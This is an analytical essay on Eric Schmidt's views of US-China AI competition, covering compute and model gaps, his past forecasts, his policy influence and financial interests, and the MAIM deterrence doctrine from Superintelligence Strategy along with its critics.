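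Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that it attributed to distillation by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said it was not the only explanation for their progress. If the analysts are right, blocking distillation will slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

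The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3% to 12%.

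Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country might have many medium-sized data centers or rent computing power abroad, as China does on a large scale. The Russian-language ServerNews article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's access to foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of about a million H100s, or twelve times Horinger's capacity. It gave a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, though the November restrictions may prevent that. Estimates of the overall American advantage are therefore lower than 14 to 1. Wang put it at roughly 7 to 1, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at about 9 to 1.

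China's own chips are further behind than those ratios suggest. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease by 2028, but also expects Nvidia to increase its lead in computing power per chip.

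China's best advantage is electricity, which Yew and Wen thought could help it narrow the gap with the United States (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Plentiful power lets Huawei run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for chips Huawei can't produce.

### Schmidt's forecasts

Schmidt was summarizing the Chinese government's plan when he said, in roughly these words, that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and lead by 2025. He was speaking at a 2017 conference where Scharre interviewed him, and the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows the context. People often credit him with the prediction. Defense One quoted the passage correctly as the plan's timeline, but its headline presented it as Schmidt's own forecast.

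His summary also exaggerated the plan, which the Chinese government had published that July. The plan called for China to lead the world in only some AI technologies and applications by 2025. Still, Schmidt took the dates seriously and used them to argue for an American national strategy.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked about the next five years. He assumed the American lead would continue but China would catch up extremely quickly, so that in five years the two would "possibly" be at the same level. He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States by then. Defense One quoted him as saying that China would catch up after the five years, but in the transcript he says it would catch up during them.

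Neither timetable was right about the most capable models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five years after the speech, no Chinese company had a comparable product. China did not lead in 2025 either, since CAISI still found its best model eight months behind in April 2026. Schmidt was right that China would improve very fast, and he hedged his forecast, so he was less wrong than the headline. But when he chaired the NSCAI, he again thought China was likely to catch up in a few years, according to CBS News' *Tech giant Eric Schmidt warns China is catching up*.

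Schmidt's 2022 essay warned that China could become the preeminent AI power within a decade, or by 2032. Less than half of that time has passed, so the earlier misses do not refute the warning. The narrow gap in models makes it plausible, although the wide gap in chips counts against it. Because Schmidt wrote "could", even an American lead in 2032 would not strictly prove him wrong. He also gave no probability, and without one, a forecast that almost nothing can refute is weak grounds for an expensive policy.

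### Why a small gap helps both sides

If the United States leads by only six to nine months, one Chinese breakthrough or one long American pause could end the lead. Anyone who thinks Chinese leadership would be dangerous therefore has a reason to hurry. But such a small lead also makes it harder to believe that hurrying would produce a lasting one, and Abiri's argument against giving up safety rules for speed depends on this point.

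Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that speeding up can help the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to copy. By that reasoning, Schmidt's aim of staying two generations ahead in chips was more realistic than a lasting lead in models would be.

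The main uncertainty is whether AI will start to improve itself so quickly that a short lead grows instead of shrinking. If it does, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the critics would be wrong that nobody can win for long. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They also expect a rival to catch up once its own systems begin improving themselves.

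Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind because its real advantage is in computing power. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore use part of its computing power for safety and security and still keep up. This works only if export controls hold, an objection Parrack himself considers. He also points out that a lead in models is little use if China can steal or copy them, and that American labs are not on track to protect theirs from a foreign government. A slower pace would give them time to build that protection.

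## Schmidt's influence, interests and later views

Congress acted on much of the NSCAI's advice. According to The Wire China, it had passed 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission by June 2022. That count probably includes short provisions inside larger bills. The commission's final report mentioned China more than 600 times, although Congress had not mentioned China when it set up the commission. Paul Lekas, a former staff member, said the commission's work had redirected the conversation about AI toward geopolitics.

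The commission's effect on bigger measures is harder to isolate. The Wire China reported that the commission's final report heavily influenced a China competition bill, part of which became the CHIPS and Science Act that August, with about $52 billion for the American chip industry. But a worldwide chip shortage and lobbying by manufacturers also helped the bill advance. The link is clearer for the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024.

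Some of the commission's people went into government, including Jason Matheny, a commissioner who joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Politico's March 2022 article *A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office* reported that more than a dozen of the science office's roughly 140 officials had been associates of Schmidt, and that his philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two of them. These ties show that Schmidt had access to officials, but they don't show whether he changed their views.

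In 2021 Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private body that continues the commission's work. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's employees, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. Schmidt chairs SCSP and is its main funder, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025). At SCSP's yearly exhibition in Washington, officials and army officers mix with companies such as OpenAI and Lockheed Martin.

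### The chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The commission had recommended in 2021 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly restrict the machines, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. In May 2026 Schmidt told an SCSP audience that he had worked hard with both the Trump and Biden administrations to limit China's access to chips, according to the transcript *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026).

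That is his own account, and the idea did not start with him. In 2019, two years before the final report, American officials pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. The 2022 rules also went beyond the target of a two-generation lead. Three weeks before they came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a summit held by Schmidt's organization, SCSP, that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The commission's advice and the policy overlap, and SCSP gave the policy a platform, but the claim that Schmidt caused the controls is an inference.

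### His investments

Schmidt had large investments in AI while he advised the government to spend more on it. He still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock in 2022, according to The Wire China. CNBC's *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (2022) counted more than 50 investments that he and entities connected to him made in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules.

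Schmidt put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and owns about 1% of the company, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Anthropic announced the round that May, two months after the commission's final report and several months before the commission closed. At Anthropic's latest valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be worth nearly $10 billion. Osmonbekov (2026) calculated in *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that it could be worth $20 billion if Anthropic reaches the $2 trillion valuation it is seeking on the stock market. Schmidt declined to comment.

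In 2019 a nonprofit that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that passes investors' money to the Chinese private equity firm Hillhouse Capital. The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found the investment in tax filings and revealed it in 2024 in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Hillhouse's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu. In 2021 the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and gave it as an example of what the West faced. SCSP is a program of the same nonprofit, so profits from Chinese AI may have indirectly helped pay for SCSP's warnings about it.

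The Tech Transparency Project also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's private venture asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission agreed to help. Federal ethics rules bar officials like Schmidt from using staff time for personal purposes, but the emails do not show what the staff recommended or whether he met anyone they suggested.

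SCSP declined to comment on these findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond. When The Wire China asked about conflicts of interest two years earlier, a spokesperson said that Schmidt had answered the call to serve from three presidents and that his charitable work was nonpartisan and complied with all legal and ethical requirements. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission for its records, objected to one person with a vested interest having so much influence over federal AI policy, an objection that compliance with ethics rules does not answer.

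Schmidt's Chinese investment is embarrassing, but it can't explain his warnings. It was worth about 0.3% of his Alphabet stock, and an investor in Chinese AI has a reason to play down the threat from China. His American holdings are a stronger reason to suspect self-interest, because light regulation and federal money for AI would help the companies he owns. His drone business raises the same suspicion. At SCSP's 2025 exhibition, Goldman reported, Schmidt said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to American drone makers. A month later, his drone company, Swift Beat, made a deal to supply Ukraine.

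Schmidt's financial interests do not make his arguments wrong. They do not affect China's progress in AI, and Matheny and others without his fortune shared many of his views. But a financial interest matters more when an argument rests on the speaker's judgment. Readers can check a talent ranking regardless of who cites it, but they have to take Schmidt's forecast about China largely on trust, so they have more reason to be skeptical of the forecast.

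### Against early regulation and a pause

Schmidt disagrees most sharply with the critics of race framing over domestic rules. In a December 2021 interview quoted by the Tech Transparency Project, he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" and then working out how to regulate it. He said that acting sooner would slow everyone down and that China was not letting regulation stop things.

Schmidt was wrong about China. The Chinese government spent much of 2021 punishing the country's largest technology companies, and by the end of the year its regulators had finalized rules for algorithms that recommend content. Waiting also makes sense only for harms a country can recover from, and the critics who worry about losing control of AI think the first disaster might be too large to learn from.

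In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Schmidt opposed this because it would "simply benefit China", though he also wanted developers to meet quickly and discuss guardrails. His later estimates weaken the objection. He said in 2026 that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind. If the gap was at least that wide in 2023, a six-month pause would have used up at most half the lead. His objection would be much stronger today, because he now puts the gap at six months.

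### Superintelligence Strategy

Schmidt's 2022 essay did not address superintelligence. He made it his main subject in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that the three warned that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire. A congressional commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI four months before the paper appeared.

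*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper Schmidt co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argues that a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence wrongly assumes China would not interfere. If the United States built superintelligence and controlled it, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China would suffer along with everyone else. Either prospect gives Beijing a reason to stop the project, and it would know where to look because the data center would be too large to hide.

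The paper's alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the reply. MAIM is meant to work as follows:

1. A state begins a project that might give it sole control of superintelligence. An important warning sign is AI that does AI research by itself, much faster than people can.
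2. A rival finds out through spying.
3. The rival sabotages the project quietly, for example by getting hackers or insiders to corrupt a training run.
4. If that fails, the rival moves to open cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply, and in the end it may bomb the data center.
5. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat already exists because big AI projects are fragile, and they think governments should make it more stable. They suggest that states tell each other how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and consider inspections.

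Much of the 2022 program survives in the other two parts of the strategy. Under "competitiveness" they want the United States to make more of its own AI chips and drones, partly in case of a war over Taiwan. Under "nonproliferation" they want governments to track advanced chips and stop thieves from copying powerful models. The essay had asked the major powers to slow the spread of AI weapons, but here the main worry is terrorists and other rogue actors, who threaten both the United States and China.

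In a substantial change, Schmidt now considered how a rival might respond to an American lead. He and his coauthors warned that a large enough lead could provoke attacks on a country's data centers. The United States is supposed to compete hard in chips, talent and AI without appearing to seek a monopoly, but China would have to judge from outside which of the two it was doing. The paper doesn't solve this problem.

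At the 2025 exhibition, Schmidt illustrated the danger with the example of a rival only six months behind. Normally that would be a fairly stable balance. But if AI began to improve steeply, the country in second place might conclude that it would never catch up and consider bombing the leader's data centers. This doctrine, MAIM, comes from the 2025 paper, though Goldman traced it to *The Age of AI*.

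### A similar warning with a different remedy

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had reached much the same diagnosis shortly before, in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. It assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if both assumptions are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses the race. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, which would destroy the advantage the winner sought. They also warn that even a controlled superintelligence could give a few people enough power to escape democratic checks, a danger that Schmidt and his coauthors emphasize less.

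Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should cooperate to avoid the race. Changing the earlier invented example shows why this might be easier than it sounds. Winning is still worth 100 and losing 40, but racing is now more dangerous, with a 5% risk of disaster if both states are careful, 40% if one is fast and 50% if both are. A state facing a careful rival expects 66.5 from being careful and 56.4 from going fast, so it has no reason to cheat. Against a fast rival, going fast is still better, at 35 compared with 27.6. Each state will therefore be careful if it trusts the other to be. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and it is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma because inspections and reassurance can be enough.

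Agreement would be harder if a government thought racing was only moderately dangerous, as in the original example. MAIM is designed for that case, since it relies on a threat instead of trust. But both agreement and MAIM depend on each state being able to see what the other is building.

### Objections to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress toward superintelligence has no sign as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state that watches data centers and chip purchases might miss a better algorithm, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Schmidt had raised the same difficulty in his essay. When the moderator at SCSP's 2026 exhibition asked him what it meant for deterrence that nobody can count AI systems or track them by satellite, he talked about how models work and where the military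 could get training data.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that threatening sabotage would be effective. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of ruinous retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and it may only delay a project whose owner can repair the damage or move the work elsewhere. A state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide and disperse its computers, which would make inspections harder. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centers is either hard to believe or very dangerous, as Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war suggest.

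In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the premise that winning the race would let a country completely dominate the losers. If they are right, the losers have much less reason to risk a war over the race. They prefer international cooperation but leave room for carefully designed deterrence, so they oppose racing more firmly than they oppose MAIM.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear red line. Much Cold War deterrence did work this way, but each side knew roughly what weapons the other had. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how China might react to an American Manhattan Project than as a system governments could rely on.

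### Chinese open models and the six-month gap

Schmidt soon turned back toward the AI that already exists. In two New York Times articles in 2025, he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst who works with him, presented China as a country to learn from. *DeepSeek. Temu. TikTok. China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead* appeared in May. In August, *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America* argued that it was uncertain how soon anyone could build AGI, and that the American industry's fixation on it risked letting China get ahead in putting ordinary AI to use. That argument fits poorly with a strategy for deterring attempts at superintelligence, although a government can prepare for something without making it an industry's only goal. The August article also argues for competing with China, this time in adopting AI.

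His main worry about China is now its open models, which companies publish for anyone to download and change. He raised it at SCSP's exhibition in May 2026, and Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) posted the talk on May 13. The date has caused some confusion. A clip of the talk spread in China that June, and IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) confirmed that the clip was genuine but called the event the second exhibition, which Goldman's report places in June 2025.

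Schmidt said he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's effort to spread models that nobody controls. If a closed American model causes trouble, the authorities know which company to call. A terrorist could take an open model and add dangerous abilities to it. He wanted the countries and companies involved to agree on restrictions, and compared the difficulty to that faced by OPEC, the oil cartel whose members gain by breaking their own limits. He also admitted that the chip controls had become less effective, because Chinese engineers were using clever software to get good results from slower chips.

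Schmidt also has a commercial interest. He has invested in Mistral AI and Reflection AI, according to The Straits Times, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers of open models. The risk he describes is real, but it applies to Western open models as well as Chinese ones.

On October 22, 2026, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, Schmidt reportedly said that China was about six months behind the United States in AI but ahead in cost and speed of deployment, and that most countries would end up using Chinese models. He added that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. The source is 中国日报's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), a short item with a video clip from the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily. How Is Incorruptible Going?'s *Masters of Scale Summit (Presidio Theatre, SF)* (2026), an author's event page, lists Schmidt among the speakers,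 which is evidence that he was there but not of what he said.

Schmidt's six-month estimate is well documented. He gave it at the exhibition in May, again in a conversation with the economist Alan Blinder that ZN.ua reported in July, and in a filmed interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which InternetUA summarized in October. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) covers the same interview but not the part about China. The conciliatory remarks are less well documented, since a state newspaper has a reason to select them. But they are consistent with his appearance in July 2025 at the opening of an AI conference in Shanghai, where business leaders called for more cooperation, according to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025).

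### What changed after 2022

Schmidt's friendlier tone toward China predates the essay. In November 2019, while he chaired the commission, he told Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. The source is a summary by a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which the Tech Transparency Project cited, so this too is a Chinese account. But the essay's plan for continued trade and joint research is consistent with those remarks. His fear that the world will run on Chinese models also extends the essay's fear of Chinese platforms to a newer product.

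His views on chips and superintelligence changed more. In 2022 he wanted to keep China two generations behind in chips, but by 2026 he thought it had come within six months of the United States in AI despite the controls he had supported. He had also come to think that trying for total victory could cause a war. By his estimate, the United States and China are now as close as the two rivals in his story about bombing data centers, although he does not think AI has reached the point where the follower could never catch up.

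Schmidt's views on regulation have changed less. The agreement he called for in May 2026 would bind rivals as well as Americans, as the limits in his essay would have. According to InternetUA's summary of the Norwegian interview, he still complained that European rules made it impossible to build large AI companies in Europe.
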